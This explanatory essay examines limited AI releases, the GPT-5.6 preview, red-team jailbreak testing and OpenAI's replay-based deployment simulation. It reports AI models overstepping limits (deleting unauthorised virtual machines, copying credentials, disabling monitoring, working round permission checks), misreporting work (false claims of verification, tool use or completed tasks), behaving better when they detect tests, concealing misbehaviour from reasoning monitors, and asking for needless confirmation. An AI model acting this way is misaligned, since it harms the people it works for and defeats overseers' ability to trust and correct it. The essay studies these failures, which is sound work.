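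Reports of reckless behaviour kept coming from staff use. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered, monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working round broken permission checks and sometimes exaggerating what a user had authorised. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' wishes as "low", up from "very low" in the spring. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so the new rating doesn't seem to come from partner or public use.

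The tests behind the looser rules relied on records of real use. To measure false alarms on defensive programming, Anthropic sampled traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both generally available. To test the new rule on vulnerabilities, it used requests its monitoring probes had flagged, but it did not say which customers had made them. If some came from Project Glasswing, the partners' sessions did eventually help adjust the public safeguards by showing which defensive work the classifiers should allow.

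## GPT-5.6 in June 2026: a short preview and the charge of delay

OpenAI restricted its next major model, GPT-5.6, because the US government asked it to, whereas Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and released it to everyone 13 days later. It published a system card at the start of the preview and another at the end. GPT-5.6 is a good test of the complaint that limited deployment may delay a decision without providing evidence for it, because anyone can compare the two cards and look for lessons from the partners' use.

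### The preview and the order behind it

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), goes further, reporting that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers and that OpenAI had named none of them.

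President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for vetting the most advanced models before release. The Associated Press described a review of up to 30 days before a model reaches the public. Two law firms instead read the order as giving the government up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer identify together (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*; A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). If the law firms are right, the public could wait longer than a month, because the partner stage comes after the government's 30 days. Earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive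 order after postponement last month* (2026).

A third law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, so the GPT-5.6 preview came before the scheme was due. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, doubted that the review was voluntary in practice. The doubt is reasonable because the government had forced Claude Fable 5 offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused the review.

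OpenAI agreed but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to broader availability within weeks.

Outsiders know little about how companies get on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the government's trusted partner programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reports confusion about it outside the administration. The sampling objection is hard to assess without knowing how companies are chosen. With Project Glasswing, people at least knew that Anthropic had picked organisations that maintain important software. A company that values its place on a list may also hesitate to criticise the product publicly.

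OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July (Xinhua, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family*, 2026). The Commerce Department had cleared the model, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) called it the first American frontier model to go through such a process. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had already begun "expanding preview access globally" on the evening of 7 July, so the tightest restriction lasted only about 11 days.

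### What changed between the two system cards

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the day the preview began and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on the day of general release. Most of the text is the same in both.

| Part of the card | 26 June | 9 July | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings | High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, below High for AI self-improvement | Same | No change |
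| Everyday safety, health, factual errors, bias | OpenAI's own tests | Same conclusions | No change |
| Hacking ability | Tests by OpenAI and the security company Irregular | Adds tests by the AI Security Institute | Outside testers |
| Sabotage and ease of monitoring | Tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | Adds tests by the AI Security Institute | Outside testers |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | More than 700,000 GPU hours | Same | No change |
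| Human attacks on the safeguards | Mentioned without results | Adds four private teams and the AI Security Institute | Outside testers |
| Dangerous cyber test cases the monitors caught | 81.6% | 80.6% | Not stated |
| Amount of cyber activity blocked | No figure | About ten times more than with earlier models | Not stated |
| Verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general release | OpenAI's internal review |

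OpenAI attributes none of these changes to the partners. The final card doesn't give the number of requests the partners made, how often the safeguards blocked those requests or what the partners complained about. OpenAI may still have collected such evidence. Both cards summarise a longer internal report, and OpenAI kept some of the report's details private because they could help attackers. For example, partner complaints might have prompted a feature, described only in the final card, that lets users retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

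The automated testing did not depend on the partners either. OpenAI had already used the 700,000 hours of computing, measured in Nvidia A100 chip time, when it published the first card. (One such chip would need about 80 years.) The testing searched for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened them. This shows that OpenAI fixed one weakness, but it is little evidence about weaknesses the search did not find.

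The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see at once how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A real attacker lacks these advantages and would probably need much longer. OpenAI's stated aim was to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort", but the published results don't establish how much an outsider would need.

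The four private teams had similar access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. None of this work required partners to be using the model, since a company could let testers attack a model that nobody else can use.

The institute also asked Sol to attack a simulated company network. Sol completed the 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the models were equally good. The institute concluded that Sol could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside.

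OpenAI narrowed one claim in the safeguards chapter between the June and July cards. In June it wrote that its testing suggested models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them "in real attacks". In July it wrote that they are better at this than at reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks "against hardened targets". The new wording fits the institute's finding better because it doesn't rule out success against weak targets. OpenAI doesn't explain the edit, and the broader wording remains in the July card's introduction.

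The tenfold rise in blocking is harder to interpret. It compares Sol with earlier models, not with Sol at the start of the preview, so it may not reflect any change made in those 13 days. OpenAI also reports that the model that makes the final blocking decision performs about as well as the one it used for GPT-5.5. If the older system already caught a similar share of clearly dangerous requests, much of the increase probably comes from borderline work that OpenAI used to allow. Some of that work will be harmless, and the partners were in a good position to show how much.

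Both cards contain evidence from real use, but it comes from OpenAI's own staff. One employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it deleted work on three others without asking. It also copied login credentials between machines without permission, and wrote in a research draft that it had verified a calculation when it had not. OpenAI monitored staff use and found that serious unwanted actions were rare, but more frequent than with GPT-5.5. As with Claude Mythos Preview, staff use revealed accidental failures before any partner had access.

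### How to tell learning from waiting

A trial can end in release on the expected day and still have been informative, since good results may have confirmed the plan. Five features of a trial help outsiders judge whether the developer was learning or just waiting:

- a stated question
- a decision rule
- an end date
- published results
- a decision that could have gone the other way

OpenAI wrote that safeguards might block or delay legitimate work, and that the preview was partly "designed to test" this. It wanted to know whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish normal work reliably and efficiently. Vetted partners are well suited to testing the effect on legitimate work, because they have real work to do and will notice interruptions.

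The group was small for the purpose, though. Twenty organisations can send millions of requests, enough to measure precisely how often the safeguards interrupt those organisations. But if the safeguards would badly disrupt one organisation in 20, a random sample of 20 would include none of the affected ones about 36% of the time, and this sample was not random. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. A partner that used only a relaxed version would have provided little evidence about how the full safeguards affect normal work.

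OpenAI published no decision rule. It could have said, for instance, that it would loosen the classifiers if they wrongly blocked more than 2% of partners' coding sessions, or postpone the launch if testers found a universal jailbreak in less than a week. By contrast, Nolla's acne trial in Utah has a clear rule, a 95% pass mark.

The preview's only end date was "the coming weeks". A firm date protects the public from a trial that drags on because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. But a date can make the results irrelevant if it commits the developer to releasing the model that day. A better deadline would be a date by which someone must decide whether to release the model, extend the trial or withdraw the model.

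A company can learn a great deal without publishing its results, but outsiders can't check whether it did unless it publishes them. The final card publishes enough to check this for the outside testers, including results that embarrass OpenAI, but not for the partners.

The possibility of a different decision matters most, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks its safeguards are 90% likely to be good enough. A launch with good safeguards is worth 10 units, a launch with bad ones costs 50, and no launch is worth nothing. An immediate launch is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units on average, so the developer would go ahead. Now add a trial that detects bad safeguards with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the developer cancels the launch whenever the trial detects a problem, the average value is

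0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 50 = 4 + 5*d*

The trial is therefore worth 5*d* units, minus the loss from waiting. Skilled attackers might detect bad safeguards 60% of the time, which makes their trial worth 3 units before subtracting that loss. Friendly partners who never attack the safeguards might detect bad ones 2% of the time, which makes their trial worth 0.1 units on the same basis. If the loss is 0.5 units, only the attackers' trial is worth running. If the developer would launch regardless of the result, neither trial is worth anything, even if it produces good data.

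There are signs that OpenAI expected to launch GPT-5.6 whatever the partners reported. Before the preview had produced any results, it published prices and promised general release within weeks. The AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks did not stop the launch. But the government could have withheld its approval, and its treatment of Fable 5 suggests that this was a real possibility. The preview may also have informed smaller decisions, such as how strictly to set a classifier, without affecting the launch date.

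Based on the published evidence, the delay objection is mostly right about the partner stage. The two weeks gave the testers more time, but simply postponing the release would have done that too.

### The case against waiting

The term "staged release" has become vaguer since GPT-2 and now usually means giving the same model to a few people first, which is sometimes pointless. If a new model can do little more than those already available, there is little change for a limited stage to ease. A developer that tests thoroughly, leaves a margin for error, builds strong protections and watches for misuse may also have little left to learn from a limited stage. The stage is most useful to a developer that does these things badly, because it will face more surprises.

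The evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed in this respect. Irregular judged Sol's hacking skills equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better. On its hardest test, which involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. OpenAI, however, called Sol a "step change" in capabilities, and the AI Security Institute's network attack results support that description. The institute also broke the safeguards easily, which suggests that OpenAI was not yet doing everything else well. This favours some kind of restricted stage, but one with more people trying to break the safeguards.

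The essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, which includes GPT-5.6 among its examples, argues against delay more broadly. Its main concern is that an AI, or a few people who control one, could seize power. On this view, the most dangerous step happens inside the company, when staff use a new model to build its successor. If the new model has bad goals, it may pass them on before the public has seen either model. Delaying public release doesn't prevent this. It also leaves outsiders further behind, so society has less time to understand and respond to the technology, and fewer people can use the best models for safety research. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

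Giving the model to a few partners still delays most of its benefits, because they come from wide use. A government learns much less about a model's effects from twenty companies than from its own citizens using it every day.

GPT-5.6 fits part of this argument. OpenAI wrote that its staff had used the model to speed up their development work significantly, and nothing in its announcement suggests that the government's request limited that use. But a wait of 13 days can't have left society much less prepared. If every model were delayed by 30 days, the public would stay about 30 days behind, however many models followed. The gap in capability would grow only if progress sped up or the reviews got longer. The argument is stronger against a wait like the one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had for 105 days before the public got Fable 5.

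The essay is also tentative. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, finds the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, and expects delay to be harmful in the long run. It also concedes that public release helps rivals do AI research faster, which may be the greatest drawback of openness. Whether a delay is justified therefore depends largely on which danger is more urgent. The US government was worried about cyberattacks, and the essay's case against delay is weakest for near-term misuse risks like these.

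### Delay that teaches nothing

A delay can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from it, most obviously because it gives defenders a head start. This benefit doesn't depend on the partners being representative or on anyone counting anything.

Two weeks is very little time to repair software, though. The serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average, so a partner that found such a flaw on the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview would typically have fixed it at about the time of general release. Other organisations would still have had to install the fix. The 90 days in the early drafts of the executive order would have matched the usual disclosure period for flaws. Glasswing had more partners, and they had 63 days.

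Giving some defenders early access makes the others wait. OpenAI argues that broad access currently does more good than harm, because its models help people repair software more than they help them attack it, and that this advantage may shrink. If so, each week of restriction hurts defenders more than attackers. The institute's results complicate this argument, because Sol did well against a small network with weak security, and organisations with such networks are probably slow to install fixes and unlikely to be among twenty government-approved partners. Early access for the partners helps these organisations only if a partner repairs the software they use, but to benefit from broad access they would need staff who can use the models.

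The other reason to wait is to keep the option of withdrawing the model. While twenty organisations have a model, its developer can withdraw it with little disruption. After general release, withdrawal disrupts many more people, as the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 did, and it cannot undo harm already done. The option matters most when release is irreversible, as it was for GPT-2, and less when the model runs on the developer's own computers.

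Someone also has to be looking for a reason to stop. During the GPT-5.6 preview, the red teams were the most likely to find one, and they could have gone on attacking the model without any partners. The strongest defence of the 13-day preview is therefore that it gave the testers more time to find jailbreaks and OpenAI more time to fix them while few people had access. That is a reason to make a delay last as long as the testing and repairs take. By that measure the preview may have been too short, because OpenAI launched while the institute still expected to find more universal jailbreaks.

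## Replaying past conversations: an alternative to a limited release

The roughly twenty partners in the GPT-5.6 preview could show OpenAI little about how ordinary people would use the model. But hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's older models, so it already has a record of what they ask. It can have a new model respond to those past conversations before anyone outside the company gets access.

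OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it and tests it on the company's own releases. No user sees the new model's replies, so a bad reply harms nobody. Unlike a trial with real people, the method lets a developer study typical users without exposing them to an untested model.

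### How deployment simulation works

1. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour on the list, another model labels every reply, following fixed instructions. The share of replies it labels as bad is the forecast.
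5. After release, OpenAI runs the same labelling on real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for a museum's opening hours, and it looked them up and answered. The replay deletes that answer and has GPT-5.4 respond instead. If GPT-5.4 falsely claims to have looked up the hours, the grader records one case of lying about tools.

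The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The sample leaves out business customers, outside developers' traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who have not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

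Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. GPT-5.4 was a fairer test. They registered forecasts publicly before its release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

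### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

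Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Counting these as misses is fair, because a test that always gives the same score can't reveal a change. Excluding them shrinks the simulation's lead to 9 correct predictions against 7, out of 10. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those where little changed, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

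The simulation also forecasts how often each problem will occur. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were far larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
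| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools accurately predicted that the rate would triple. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate, the forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled.

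Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time. Its good predictions for lying about tools roughly offset its bad ones for invented facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall.

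Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation is most useful when rates change. It was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This defence is weaker than it looks, because choosing the categories that changed guarantees that the assumption of no change will be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. A developer deciding whether to release a model also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

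After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates incorrectly, which made the simulation look better than it was. They had also made an error that weakened the difficult-prompt forecasts. They corrected both errors, although this made the simulation look worse. It still forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers acknowledge that this no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

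Publishing numbers like these lets other people hold a developer to them. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. The later study measured 63.4. If both figures use the same definition of a violation, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.4. The error is modest, but GPT-5.2's rate was 56.0, so OpenAI had forecast an improvement when the problem became slightly worse.

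### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people start asking the new model for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 and replayed them with the same model. Since the model and the conversations matched real use, any gap between the replay and the real rate had to come from the simulation or from chance. To measure the effect of different conversations, they compared this replay with the earlier one, in which GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's users.

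The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the kind that serves real users, and say they have since fixed this. Using newer conversations may also help, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next.

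This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 was a fairly small step from GPT-5.2, so people had little reason to use it differently. The study can't show how large the error would be after a bigger advance.

It also provides only one example of the search for new misbehaviour succeeding. The automated auditor found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, when the researchers replayed that release in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new problem, so there was nothing for the simulation to predict. The researchers concluded that any new problem affected fewer than about 3 replies per 100,000. That conclusion assumes that the auditor notices every problem that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and one success with a fairly common problem is weak evidence that it does.

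AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions have effects. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. That model can use a copy of the original files, a record of what happened the first time, a database of past responses and read-only connections to other services.

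OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. When the simulation had little information to work from, the judge picked it 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulation had all the extra information, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Models that recognise a test

Deployment simulation also addresses a problem that affects almost all safety testing. If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users, and a good result is then weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Real use avoids this problem because there is no test to detect, which is a strong reason to want evidence from it even when the available tests are otherwise good.

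Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
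| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secret disobedience | 99.99% | 62% |
| Coding tests (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 29% |
| Mathematics competition (AIME) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The first column makes ordinary tests look worse than they are. A competition problem is obviously a test, but a model can't solve it just by recognizing it as one. The second column matters more, especially for the tests of secret disobedience, because a model that expects someone to be watching has a reason to obey. On both measures, replayed conversations were very close to real ones.

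Replays matched real use less closely for a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 staff coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had produced. Simulated coding tasks may contain more clues than replayed chats, or Astra may be better at noticing them. OpenAI puts more weight on the results from its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. But Sol is a weaker model and may overlook clues that Astra notices.

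### Replaying public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these forecasts. OpenAI therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Participants had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free use of older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less. This is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

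In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the trial to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

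Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, and seeing it helps graders recognise dishonesty. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for cases where a model conceals its uncertainty, because such an answer may look normal on its own.

A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why, but suggest that both methods may largely measure ordinary quality rather than dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour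 OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed people's conversations with GPT-5.5 to forecast how the new model would behave. It expected Sol to produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Sol would also say that unfinished work was complete about 30% less often. OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none.

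OpenAI tested each change at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of tests. With 20 categories, as in the earlier study, about two changes could look significant by chance. OpenAI reported four, so some of them may be noise.

OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk. The rate is low, but an increase of 0.02 percentage points means about 200,000 more such replies in every billion, before other safeguards intervene. OpenAI says the model met its "safety bar" but doesn't give a number for that bar. It also says simulations have informed its release decisions, but it gives no example of a release it changed or delayed.

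The final step is to compare the forecasts with what happens after release. OpenAI could not do this fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation too much since that model's system card. It promised to make such comparisons a priority in future.

The simulation of staff coding work has some support from real use. It predicted that Sol would take severely unwanted actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, more often than GPT-5.5 would. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in its staff's actual use.

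For Astra, the same kind of simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol on the same tasks. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the monitor that raises these flags relies partly on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there, so some of the drop may come from worse detection. Astra's greater awareness of tests could also have improved its behaviour. OpenAI checked for this by excluding every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check can't rule out cases where a model recognised the test without writing that down.

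### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Yet a model that handles billions of messages would produce that failure hundreds of times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same question might produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the question's elicitation probability, *p*. Asking the question once almost always produces a refusal, but measuring *p* shows how close the model came to failing.

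The largest values of *p* matter most, and they grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. Jones and colleagues convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the score of the most dangerous question among *n* should follow a straight line:

score = *A* + *B* × ln *n*

The developer measures *p* for each question in a small test, fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it to a larger *n*. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor.

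Suppose, for illustration, that the most dangerous question in a hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the most dangerous question |
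|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |

A tester who asked each of the thousand questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 0.3%, but that bound doesn't show whether a much more dangerous question exists. According to the forecast, 100,000 questions probably include one that gets a harmful answer 1.7% of the time. Someone who found that question and asked it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting a harmful answer.

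Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how dangerous the worst question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% were that close.

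A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a minority of forecasts must have missed by much more, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A line through only ten points also depends heavily on which questions were sampled. The method did usually err on the side of caution, underestimating the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

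The forecasts also assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest that developers could collect realistic questions from past use or a small beta test. Their method would make a limited deployment more informative, because the developer could learn from near misses as well as failures.

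Measuring a very small *p* by repeating a question millions of times would take too much computation. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer, but a model can express the same instructions in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to cover these variations with less computation. The method alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collects harmful answers from that version, and weights each answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 100,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as one hundred-thousandth of a case.

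Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for deployment simulation, which is to replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then adjust the estimated failure rates to account for the oversampling. This could reveal rarer failures, but only if the old conversations contain something that triggers them.

### What is left for a limited release to do

Replaying old conversations is probably better than a preview with vetted partners for finding accidental failures in ordinary chats. Twenty companies using a model for work would rarely produce a conversation in which a lonely person comes to depend on it. A replay includes conversations with such people without exposing them to the new model. It also lets the developer grade the new model's replies, whereas OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o in April 2025 relied largely on whether users liked the model. A developer could also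 run new classifiers on those replies to estimate how often the classifiers would block harmless users.

A replay requires an earlier product with similar users. OpenAI could not have run one before it first offered GPT-3 to customers, and neither could Nolla before its system first prescribed acne medicine. Even an established company learns little from a replay about uses that only the new model makes possible, because nobody asked the old model for them.

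OpenAI's version also stops after one reply, so it can't show how people respond to the new model. This may be why it forecast 10.6 cases of encouraging emotional reliance per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 32.1. Emotional reliance develops over many messages, and in the replay the old model had written all the earlier replies. This explanation is uncertain because preliminary experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts much.

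The biggest gap in replay testing is its coverage of attackers. Old conversations contain jailbreaks designed for the old model. If the new model refuses one, a real attacker will try something else, but the replay ends there. The sample probably also contains too few attackers, since someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share data. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement for it.

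A small release to randomly chosen users would work well after a replay, because the developer would already have a forecast to check. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking implied about 2 cases in the first 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, while the real rate implied about 35. A developer that had promised to pause if any serious problem was more than five times as common as forecast would have noticed the error almost immediately, while most users still had the old model.
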